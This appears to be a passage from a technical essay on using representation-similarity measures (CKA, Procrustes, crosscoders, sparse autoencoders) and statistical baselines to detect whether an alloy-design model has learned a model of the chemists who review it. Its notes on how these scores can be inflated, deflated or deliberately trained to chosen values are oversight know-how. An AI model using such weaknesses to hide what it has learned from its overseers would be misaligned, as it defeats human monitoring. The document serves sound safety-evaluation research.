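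Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. **X** and **Y** are first scaled to norm 1, and the narrower one is padded with zeros if necessary. The squared distance is then the smallest value of ‖**Y** − **XR**‖² over all rotations and reflections **R**. Like CKA, it takes the size of each direction into account, but it gives the largest directions less weight than CKA does.

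Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained layer, then measures how well the combination performs. The developer could connect the candidate's early layers to the later layers of the human-data reference and test whether the combined network predicts chemists' verdicts. The connecting layer might learn to predict some verdicts by itself, so she should also connect the no-human reference's early layers to the same later layers and compare the two results.

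### Ten extra directions

A simple example shows how little a human-specific difference may change CKA. Suppose the no-human reference represents its inputs along *d* directions, all uncorrelated and all with the same variance. The human-data reference has the same *d* directions and *m* more that represent something about people, with the same variance again. If we choose units so that each direction contributes 1, then ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² = *d*, ‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ = √*d* and ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖ = √(*d* + *m*). So

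CKA = *d* / √(*d*(*d* + *m*)) = 1/√(1 + *m*/*d*).

With *d* = 100, one extra direction gives a CKA of 0.995 and ten give 0.953. The score falls below 0.90 only with 24 or more. Parra's English-trained models, which differed mainly in seed, had a CKA of 0.90 with each other. Ten separate directions for what chemists approve of would therefore lower the score less than half as much as a change of seed did in his experiment.

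Directions in real networks differ in variance, and CKA is even less sensitive to those with low variance. If each extra direction has *r* times the variance of an ordinary one, the formula for CKA becomes 1/√(1 + *mr*²/*d*). Ten human directions with a tenth of the usual variance give a CKA of 0.9995. The best possible Procrustes match, where 1 is perfect, is 1/√(1 + *mr*/*d*), or 0.995 in the same case. This is also close to 1, but the shortfall is ten times as large because *r* isn't squared.

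By contrast, one extra direction with ten times the usual variance lowers CKA to 0.71, even if it represents something trivial, such as whether the text is a notebook entry. A low score between the references could therefore come from page layout, and a high score doesn't rule out a detailed model of the referees.

### Weak directions that matter

This problem matters because the directions with the most variance are often not the ones that matter most for a network's behaviour. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of a BERT model, which has 768 dimensions, and deleted its principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which its activations vary), starting with those with the least variance. After each deletion, they measured how far the result was from the original. They also trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Their threshold was the distance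 between models with different seeds.

CKA didn't cross that threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85% of the components deleted and the probe at 70% accuracy, and weighted CCA with about 55% deleted and the probe at 75%. So a network could lose over half of its above-chance accuracy on a task while its CKA score changed no more than it would with a different seed.

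Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure ranked differences in what the networks could do. When the networks differed in which components remained, the rank correlation was 0.87 for weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. When the layers came from different depths, which is a much larger change, CKA did slightly better than the other two. None of the measures predicted well how separately trained models would handle unusual sentences involving antonyms or numbers, with a best correlation of 0.24.

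There is also reason to think that a model of a person would be among the weaker directions. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent properties of its input, one computable by a linear rule and the other by a more complicated rule. The easier property accounted for much more of the variance. For an alloy, whether it contains rhenium is an easy property, and whether a cautious referee would find it unfamiliar is a harder one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that such biases can make two networks look either more or less similar than their computations are.

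Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour in more recent language models either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computed CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 language models and concluded that models can have similar representations but reason differently. A candidate that has a high CKA score with the no-human reference may therefore still treat chemists differently than the reference does.

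### Scores that change for the wrong reasons

CKA can also fall sharply when very little has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied an image network's activations for 10,000 pictures and, in the copy, shifted the activations for one class away from the rest. They chose the direction so that the same linear classifier could still sort the pictures in both versions with over 90% accuracy. As the shift grew, CKA between the original and the copy fell to almost zero. Moving the activations for a single picture far enough also lowered the score. Real networks can produce such outliers on their own, such as the Qwen activations that were up to ten times the typical length. If the no-human reference produces outliers for a few notebook entries, those entries could determine its score.

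Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce CKA scores they chose between its own layers. They could raise or lower all of these scores while accuracy on the task fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree and a goblin. These were scores within one network, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could make a candidate match a chosen reference. They advise caution with CKA when nobody knows exactly how a network was trained, which would apply to a candidate that the developer bought or downloaded.

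They themselves advise caution with CKA when nobody knows exactly how a network was trained, which would apply to a candidate the developer bought or downloaded.

According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks with the same features can still get a low score when one of them duplicates some features, scales them differently or carries redundant ones.

Unrelated networks can get a high score because the inputs resemble each other. For example, two nearly identical alloys will usually produce similar activations in any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks, each by adding heavy random noise to every weight of the same image network. On 20 pictures, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original network and a version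 of it with further training had a CKA of only 0.95.

They correct for this by building a third table from the raw inputs, subtracting the multiple of it that best fits each network's table, and comparing what remains. This lowered the score of the random pair to 0.43 and that of the related pair to 0.72, so the related pair scored higher, as one would expect. They also compared an image network with 50 others trained on different pictures, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of noisy random networks. In the third of eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 did so with ordinary CKA, and all of them did with the corrected version. From the fifth block on, almost none did even with the correction, possibly because the networks had learned different high-level concepts. The correction is easy to apply to an alloy designer, whose inputs are lists of numbers, but it may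 help least in the later layers, where a concept such as a chemist's approval seems more likely to be.

Too few inputs will also inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random data. For two layers with *P* numbers each and *N* inputs, it simplifies to *P* / (*P* + *N* + 1). With 768 numbers per layer, random data would score about 0.07 on 10,000 inputs, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.88 on 100. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the inflation is probably smaller. Still, a developer with 10,000 compositions and 100 scenes involving chemists can't directly compare the scores from the two sets.

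Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare the activations of two image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures barely changed the ordinary CKA score. A debiased version of CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for some brain areas when the scans were in the correct order.

### Scoring the differences within pairs

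The best way to make CKA more sensitive to human-specific structure is to use pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a person is involved, such as "The chemist reads that the alloy contains rhenium" and "The screening program reads that the alloy contains rhenium". For each pair, the developer subtracts one activation from the other within the same network, then computes CKA on these differences instead of on the activations. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of subtraction on grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence to cancel most of what the two versions share.

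In the earlier example, one human direction among a hundred others gave a CKA of 0.995. Suppose subtraction removes most of the variation in the materials directions, leaving the human direction with ten times the variance of each of the others. The score drops to 0.71, although the networks have not changed.

Centring can undo this gain. If every scene with a chemist activates the human direction equally, all the differences contain the same constant, and centring removes it. The scenes should therefore vary in ways that matter to a person, for example by making some alloys familiar and others strange. The developer should also report the average difference separately, since it would include any constant response to people.

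Subtraction removes the content that the two scenes in a pair share, but not the noise, so even two references trained on human data with different seeds may get a low score on the differences. The researcher needs to recompute the seed baseline on the same pairs and add control pairs with no person in either scene, such as two different screening programs. If the score between the references is just as low on the control pairs, it has little to do with people.

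### Corrections and baselines

For small probe sets, the developer should use a debiased estimator. Every input is perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonals of the two tables match whatever the networks have learned, and with few inputs the diagonals dominate. The estimator sets them to zero and corrects the remaining sums. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on modelling how drugs work, gives the formula in full. If **K** and **L** are the tables with zero diagonals, and *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are the sums of their rows, then

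*h*(**K**, **L**) = [Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ + (Σ *k*ᵢ)(Σ *l*ᵢ) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 Σ *k*ᵢ*l*ᵢ / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)),

and the debiased CKA is *h*(**K**, **L**) / √(*h*(**K**, **K**) *h*(**L**, **L**)). It can be slightly negative when the networks are unrelated. A little bias remains, because the ratio of unbiased estimates isn't itself unbiased, as *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains.

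*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more general correction, since the width and depth of networks can also distort similarity scores. The method shuffles the inputs of one network many times to see what scores arise by chance. It then rescales the real score so that anything below a threshold set near the top of these chance scores becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If the threshold were 0.60, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.75 on a linear scale. This helps when the candidate is wider or deeper than the references. But it only tests whether two networks have anything in common, and two networks that both model alloys certainly will, so the developer still needs her seed and random-removal baselines.

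A comparison should report each layer's score separately. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different sets of pictures were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Parra's gap between English and code was also much wider in the later layers. If human data lowered the score by 0.12 in only one of twelve layers, the average would fall by only 0.01.

It also helps to use more than one measure, as Davari and colleagues recommend. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) reports a corrected CKA, a Procrustes comparison and a check on whether pairs of papers keep the same order when ranked by distance. *ReSi* (2024) is a benchmark that tests measures on groups of models built to be similar within a group and different across groups. The developer can choose between measures in the same way, because her references already form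 such groups. A measure that can't separate five human-data references from five no-human ones on her probe set won't help her classify the candidate.

### Which questions need features

With these precautions, CKA can help establish whether human data changed the references more than a new seed or removing data at random did, and in which layers. The difference between the candidate's scores against the two references can also show which one it is closer to.

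Suppose the two reference models share 100 directions, the one trained with human data has 10 more, and all directions have equal variance. A candidate with all 110 of these directions and 50 of its own has a CKA score of 0.83 with the human-data reference and 0.79 with the no-human one. A second candidate, with the 100 shared directions and 50 of its own but none of the 10 human ones, scores 0.78 and 0.82. Each score means little alone, but subtracting the no-human score from the human-data score gives about +0.04 for the first candidate and −0.04 for the second. These differences are large enough to tell the candidates apart if scores vary by 0.01 between seeds, but not if they vary by 0.05.

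She can't use CKA to find out which network has something extra, because the score is the same whichever network comes first. The 0.953 in the earlier example could come from ten additional directions in either reference. Linear regression can help because it isn't symmetric. In that example, the human-data reference's activations predict all of the variance in the no-human reference's activations, but the reverse regression explains only 100/110, or 91%. With real networks, she would have to measure the explained variance on inputs that she didn't use to fit the regression.

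Neither method identifies what the extra directions represent. Ten directions for chemists' tastes and ten for the grammar of referees' comments give exactly the same score if their variances are equal. To tell them apart, she needs features, and CKA can shorten the search for them by showing which layers differ most, so she can train her crosscoder on those first. If the score shows no difference in any layer, she should train one anyway, because the score could have missed ten extra directions among a hundred.

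## How different are two models trained on the same data?

Two networks with the same design and training data still develop different internal representations if they start from different random seeds. The difference between networks that share everything except their seed or data order is the seed baseline. A difference between the human-data and no-human references is evidence that the human data had an effect only if it exceeds this baseline. Suppose human-data references with different seeds have an average CKA of 0.90 with each other, with single pairs ranging from 0.84 to 0.94. If the average CKA between the human-data and no-human references is 0.86, it falls within the range for networks trained on identical data, and the developer would have no evidence that the human data changed anything.

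She needs the baseline for both kinds of reference, because networks trained without human data may differ more from one another than networks trained with it. Five of each kind give her ten pairs trained with human data, ten pairs trained without it, and 25 mixed pairs. To calculate the gap, she subtracts the average similarity of the 25 mixed pairs from the average similarity of the 20 unmixed pairs.

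Networks that differ only in seed seem to have similar large-scale structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of the internal structure of four such language models and finds the same overall shape in each, with smaller differences that the researchers couldn't explain. They also note a tension between wanting seeds to agree and wanting a method sensitive enough to detect real differences between them. When Parra swapped English stories for code, CKA fell by 0.39, which is probably too much for a change of seed to explain. Removing some notebooks and referees' comments is a much milder change, and its effect could easily be smaller than the difference between seeds.

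### Dictionaries vary even when the network doesn't

Feature dictionaries add a second source of chance variation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the network fixed and changed only the random seed of the sparse autoencoder that describes it. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

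Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. So if the developer trained a separate dictionary for each reference and counted every unmatched feature as a difference, she could report more than half of the features as differences between two identical networks.

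Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a researcher can't discard them as nonsense. If one dictionary has no readable feature for chemists' tastes, another run might have found one.

A later experiment suggests that the instability is less serious than these percentages make it seem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the dictionary's reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also tended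 to respond to punctuation and word fragments.

Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. If a network represents something in a plane, one dictionary might describe that plane with north and east directions and another with north-east and north-west, so that none of the directions match even though the plane is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 true features in a plane. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while those outside it almost always did. A developer whose human-related features change from run to run should therefore check whether they span the same subspace before concluding they are noise.

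Longer training reduces the problem, but the unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were far more stable, with under 1% of features unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less well. The same penalty also makes shared concepts look exclusive in a crosscoder. BatchTopK avoids that fault but was as unstable as the standard method here, so the developer would have to train several crosscoders and keep the features that recur.

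When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, an automatic procedure could still find plausible explanations for the features, but the stable share fell sharply. A list of exclusive features with plausible explanations is therefore weak evidence unless the features recur in more than one run.

No published figure can replace the developer's own baseline. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) also used a similarity threshold of 0.7, but counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour, and matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of features across seeds. However, the percentage was very stable, with a standard deviation below 0.002 in most conditions. The developer may therefore be able to compare how many features match in different pairs of networks even when she can't rely on any single match.

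### Exclusive features without different data

A crosscoder can find thousands of "exclusive" features in networks that learned from the same text. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every token, with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Both networks had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and made two passes through the same billion or so tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and English stories.

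The crosscoder assigned 910 features to the mixture-of-experts network alone, 3,226 to the dense network alone and 18,940 to both. Both networks were trained on the same data, so a difference in training data can't explain any of the exclusive features. If one network had been a reference trained with human data and the other a reference trained without it, the 3,226 exclusive features would have looked like a substantial discovery.

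The cut-off explains part of the number. If *m* and *d* are the lengths of a feature's directions in the mixture-of-experts and dense networks, the measure is

Δ = ½ × ((*d* − *m*) / max(*d*, *m*) + 1).

Values below 0.3 counted as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts network and values above 0.7 as exclusive to the dense one. At 0.3, *d* is 60% of *m*, so an "exclusive" feature's direction could be more than half as long in the other network as in its own. Minder and colleagues, who compared a base model with its chat version, allowed at most a fifth, and their features fell into three separate clumps. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear three-way split, so any boundary between shared and exclusive features was somewhat arbitrary.

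The crosscoder's design may have added to the count of exclusive features. A standard crosscoder had classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two networks were almost unrelated. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that it overestimated what the networks had in common, and they then forced a set of features to have the same direction in both. But networks trained separately have unrelated axes, so a concept that both represent should usually have unrelated directions. A shared concept that doesn't fit the same-direction restriction may end up among the exclusive features.

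With only one trained network of each kind, we can't tell how many of the exclusive features come from the architecture and how many from the seed. A crosscoder trained on two dense networks with different seeds would have helped. If it had also found about 3,000 exclusive features on each side, the architecture would explain very little.

### Good models may converge anyway

The opposite problem is that networks trained on different data may end up very similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and objectives. For example, a photograph and its caption can record the same event, and a network that becomes good enough at predicting either has to represent that event. The researchers expect convergence to increase with scale because fewer representations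 work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues mainly measure neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the ten inputs that each network places closest to it and calculate the fraction that appears in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more alike. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models shared more neighbours with vision models that had never seen text. The overlap reached only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten, though unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 image-caption pairs used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong result.

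Critics disagree about what is converging. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that correcting for width and depth cuts the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stays near 0.85, so the paper restricts the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement extends further. It links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects every point, and finds that better models increasingly match in their links, though much less in the links' lengths.

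In the latest paper, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on both arguments. They show that about 88% of the tree links that two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. They also find that the CKA trend can disappear because of how the correction handles a search for the best-matching layers. The trend kept its direction at a fixed layer, and they consider global convergence an open question.

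Agreement also depends on how closely packed the inputs are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 on 1,024 image-caption pairs and 0.008 when the neighbours came from 15 million. Both models may match a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model picks a car in the same pose and the language model picks a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to ten neighbours covering a much smaller distance in a larger collection, but that smaller distance is also why the larger collection tests finer distinctions.

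Most of this dispute is about comparing image models with text models. The developer's reference models all read the same inputs, and agreement is much stronger in that case. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models with the same type of input still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Six language models from different families also ranked the distances between captions of similar objects almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The developer should therefore expect her references to look very similar on most inputs, and include many near-identical scenes involving chemists to reveal fine differences.

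Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence can't give a network information that its data lack, so a no-human reference should come to resemble the human-data reference in what it learns about metallurgy without acquiring chemists' preferences. But measurements reflect the habits of the people who made them. If a more capable no-human reference infers chemists' habits from the measurements, it will move closer to the human-data reference, and the difference between the two will understate what both have learned about people. A candidate with a model of chemists would then resemble both references, so the test would become less sensitive as the networks improved.

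Convergence also means that a high similarity to the human-data reference is almost useless as evidence by itself, since a capable candidate that never saw human data could score just as highly. The developer has to rely on the difference between the candidate's similarity scores with the two references. Narrow systems may be less affected, because Huh and colleagues expect convergence mainly among networks that perform many tasks, and a model that designs alloys performs only one.

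Even if two models agreed completely, there would still be some uncertainty about what their representations mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a direction is active for alloys that chemists like, and those alloys also contain common elements, the similarity score doesn't determine whether the direction represents chemists' preferences or the presence of common elements.

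### Other differences that could pass for human data

An unusual architecture can make the candidate differ from both references, as the mixture-of-experts comparison suggests. The simplest control is to give every reference the candidate's architecture. If the developer doesn't know that architecture, she can train references with and without human data in two architectures and check that the effect of the human data appears in both. Suppose that the two references have a CKA of 0.80 in one architecture and 0.82 in the other, while networks trained on the same data in different architectures have a CKA of 0.70. Changing the architecture then lowers CKA more than removing the human data does, so she can't tell which of the two caused a low score for a candidate of unknown architecture.

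Both references should also use the same tokenizer, preferably one built from the material they share. Developers usually build a tokenizer from the frequencies of words and fragments in a body of text, so with separate tokenizers, "hesitated" might be one token for the human-data reference and four for the no-human reference. The networks would then process the same sentence differently even if they had learned the same things. If the shared tokenizer is built from human prose, its vocabulary will carry a trace of human authorship into the no-human reference, but the same trace will be present in both.

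Differences in overall capability are harder to remove. More capable networks tend to resemble each other more, so a strong candidate may resemble the human-data reference just because that reference is the stronger one. The usual control is to compare networks at equal loss, meaning equal prediction error on the same unseen materials data. The developer saves copies of each reference during training and compares copies whose losses match. If the human-data reference reaches a loss of 1.20 after 40 billion tokens and the no-human reference reaches it after 50 billion, the developer compares those two copies. The test data should contain nothing about people, since the no-human reference would do badly on such text however well it had learned metallurgy.

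Comparing the networks at equal loss has drawbacks too. They differ in how long they trained, which can also change their activations. And if the notebooks improved the human-data reference by explaining why certain samples cracked, matching on loss removes part of a real effect of the human data. The developer should compare the networks both at equal loss and at equal training length, and put more trust in a difference that appears in both comparisons.

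She already has two controls for the amount and variety of data, the reference model trained with random data removed and the one trained without ceramics. She needs to train each control with several seeds, or she will be comparing one chance difference with another.

Text about people in the probe set is unfamiliar to a no-human reference by design. Given "The referee hesitated before approving sample 14", it may produce unusual activations because its training data had no such sentences. The human-data reference will respond differently, but that difference could reflect familiarity alone, so a low similarity score wouldn't show that the no-human reference lacks a concept of hesitation or approval.

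Text unlike a model's training data may also make the dictionary less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, who argue this and report that training a dictionary on text the model itself generated made it more stable. The developer can't fully adopt this remedy for a crosscoder, because text generated by the no-human reference would contain no people, and the features she is looking for might never be active.

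A researcher can measure the effect of novelty with a reference model trained without ceramics, because text about ceramics is as unfamiliar to that model as text about people is to the no-human reference. Suppose the human-data and no-human references have a CKA of 0.70 on scenes about people, the human-data and ceramics-free references have a CKA of 0.73 on texts about ceramics, and the seed baseline is 0.90 on both sets. The drops are then 0.20 and 0.17, which leaves only 0.03 that novelty might not explain, and that would be weak evidence for any conclusion.

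Another control matches scenes by the no-human reference's prediction error. The developer selects pairs of scenes, one with people and one without, on which this reference has equal error, so that any remaining difference is less likely to come from that error. However, the scenes with people selected this way will be the plainest ones, and may contain little information about what people are like.

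The cleanest probes are inputs of a kind that appears in every reference model's training data. If the reference trained with human data has learned what chemists approve of, this may affect how it represents even a list of elements and percentages that mentions no people. A difference on such inputs can't come from unfamiliar words, and compositions are also what an alloy designer handles in normal use. But finding no difference would be weak evidence that the network hasn't learned about chemists, because it might use that knowledge only when the text mentions one. How the choice of inputs affects similarity is also poorly understood, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) raises it as a question for the Platonic hypothesis. It is safest to report results for familiar and unfamiliar probes separately.

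### What counts as one observation

A developer who compares one network of each kind on 10,000 probe scenes can show only that those two networks differ, and two networks with different seeds always do. This is true even if the comparison gives a tiny *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the human data made no difference), which is easy to obtain with so many scenes. Similarly, measuring one bar of a new alloy 10,000 times gives a very precise result for that bar, but the next bar from the same recipe might come out differently.

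The unit of replication is the trained model, so testing more features, tokens or scenes doesn't increase the sample size. In their theory, Shi and colleagues likewise count agreement between two ways of training as reliable only if newly trained pairs of models would meet the chosen criterion with at least a stated probability.

A permutation test needs few assumptions and suits small numbers of models. Suppose the developer trains three references of each kind and calculates one number for each, such as how much more a network responds to the framing of an offer when Maria chooses than when a program does. The human-data references score 0.21, 0.25 and 0.28, and the no-human references score 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. If the human data had no effect, the labels would be arbitrary, and any three of the six networks could equally well have been the human-data ones. There are

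6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose them, and the real labels give the largest difference of all 20. The *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05. It would still be 1/20 if the human-data references had scored a hundred times higher. With five of each kind there are 252 ways, so the smallest possible value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

Some designs can't reach these values. The gap in CKA between unmixed and mixed pairs stays the same if the developer swaps the two labels throughout, so at least two of the 20 arrangements always tie for the largest gap. The best possible *p*-value with three of each kind is then 1/10. Sharing seeds also reduces the number of arrangements. If each human-data reference has a no-human counterpart with the same seed and data order, the two are related, and the developer may swap labels only within a pair. Three pairs therefore allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. *Revisiting the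 Platonic Representation Hypothesis* similarly warns that a test can shuffle related inputs only in ways that preserve their grouping.

| References of each kind | One score per model | CKA gap | Shared seeds, one score per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 1/35 = 0.029 | 1/16 = 0.063 |
| 5 | 1/252 = 0.004 | 1/126 = 0.008 | 1/32 = 0.031 |

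These are the smallest p-values each design allows, and real ones will often be larger. Shared seeds can still be worthwhile because they may remove enough chance variation to reveal a small effect, but the developer would need at least five pairs to get a p-value below 0.05.

She also has to account for the number of layers she tests. If she tests twelve layers separately at the 0.05 level, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the true probability is lower, but still too high. To avoid this, she can choose one layer in advance, or take the largest difference across all twelve and recalculate it for every relabelling in the permutation test.

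The candidate is usually a single network, which limits what a comparison can prove about it. Suppose it responds more strongly to framing than any of five reference networks of the same design trained without human data. If the candidate were just another such network, it would still rank first of the six with probability 1/6. Lowering that probability to 1/20 by ranking alone would take 19 references. A candidate score of 0.20 looks like stronger evidence than the ranking alone if all five references score below 0.06, but this assumes that networks trained without human data rarely score far from the rest, and five are too few to check that.

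## Do networks that never saw a person still develop units for faces?

Vision researchers have come closest to building a no-human reference, because faces are much easier to find and delete in photographs than a chemist's opinions are in a notebook. Their experiments also test whether the developer could skip most of the comparison by looking for a unit in her candidate that responds to faces and to little else. She could not conclude from such a unit alone that the candidate had learned from pictures of people, because networks that have never seen a face develop such units too, and some networks have them before any training.

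### ImageNet with the faces removed

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, started from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The categories are mostly objects and animals, but people appear in many of the pictures. The researchers ran a face detector over the collection, and two people then checked the pictures by eye. The researchers discarded any picture in which either checker saw a human, ape or monkey face, even in a cartoon or an artwork. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 remaining pictures, which left 662,619 pictures in 736 categories.

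Xu and colleagues used these pictures to train AlexNet, an image network. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning each slides a set of small filters across the picture. One filter's results at every position make up a channel. Three more layers turn these results into a category. For comparison, they downloaded a standard AlexNet trained on ordinary ImageNet, which includes faces.

Neither network had a category for faces, so Xu and colleagues replaced the last three layers of each with a new classifier. One version learned to sort pictures into 204 object categories and one face category, from 70 examples per category. Another learned to tell 133 people apart, from 250 photographs of each. The deprived network's new classifier was therefore trained on faces, although the filters that supplied its input were not. They repeated the accuracy tests and the search for face channels with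 a deeper network, ResNet-18, but report only its accuracies, not the number of face channels.

| | Trained without faces | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, all 205 categories | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| AlexNet, recognising a face as a face | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| AlexNet, telling people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| AlexNet, number of face-selective channels | 2 | 4 |
| AlexNet, average selective ratio of those channels | 1.29 | 3.63 |
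| ResNet-18, recognising a face as a face | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-18, telling people apart | 65.3% | 59.8% |

The deprived AlexNet was worse at recognising faces as faces but better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues explain this by how similarly each network represents different faces. They correlated the channel responses to pairs of pictures, and found that the responses to two faces were more alike in the ordinary network than in the deprived one, by 0.16 on a transformed correlation scale. When a network represents faces more similarly, they are easier to separate from objects but harder to separate from each other. For pairs of bowling pins, which neither network had learned as a category, the difference was only 0.005. This is a useful control, because a general difference in quality between the networks should have affected the bowling pins as well.

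A channel counted as face-selective if faces activated it significantly more than any category of object did. Its selective ratio is its average response to faces divided by that to the next most activating category. In the deprived network, faces activated the two face-selective channels only about 29% more strongly than the next category. The ordinary network's four channels had ratios from 1.43 to 6.66, so the weakest was only slightly more selective than the deprived network's better channel, which had a ratio of 1.36.

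Xu and colleagues trained five more deprived AlexNets to check that the face-selective channels weren't a fluke. Each developed one or two, which were less selective than those in the ordinary network. All six deprived AlexNets therefore had face-selective channels, so finding such a channel doesn't prove that a network was exposed to faces. The evidence that exposure makes the channels more selective is weaker, because the comparison included only one ordinary network, which was downloaded. If removing faces made no difference, that network would have had a 1/7 chance, or about 0.14, of ranking first of the seven. The gap in the ratios looks too large for chance, but nobody trained a second ordinary network to see how much its ratios would vary.

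The downloaded network had also learned from nearly twice as many pictures as the other, in 264 more categories. The study had no reference network trained with pictures removed at random instead, so some of the drop in face selectivity could come from having less data of any kind. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by also measuring how selective each network's best channels were for something other than faces.

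Xu and colleagues tested both networks for the inversion effect, as a sign of specifically human processing. People find upside-down faces disproportionately hard to recognise, and psychologists treat this effect as a mark of specialised face perception. The researchers showed both networks 20 faces, upright and inverted, and measured the response of the two most face-selective channels in each. The channels responded more strongly to upright faces in the ordinary network but showed no significant difference in the deprived network. A direct test confirmed that the two networks differed (*p* = 0.012).

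The researchers also used the face channels to predict the brain activity of people watching films. The deprived network's channels predicted activity in face regions less well than the ordinary network's, and the gap was largest in the fusiform face area, which is thought to process the face as a whole. In regions that respond to objects, the deprived network's channels did slightly better.

### Face units before any training

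Face-selective units can appear even in a network that has had no training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other kind of picture. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer (about 0.6%) were face-selective. These counts can't be compared with Xu's two and four channels, because Baek and Song treated each of the 13 × 13 positions in each of the layer's 256 channels as a separate unit.

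With so many units, a few would pass such a test by luck. But these units also responded more strongly to faces than to other images in new sets of pictures, and more strongly to a whole face than to the same face cut up and rearranged. A simple classifier using only 465 face units detected faces about as well as one using all 43,264 units.

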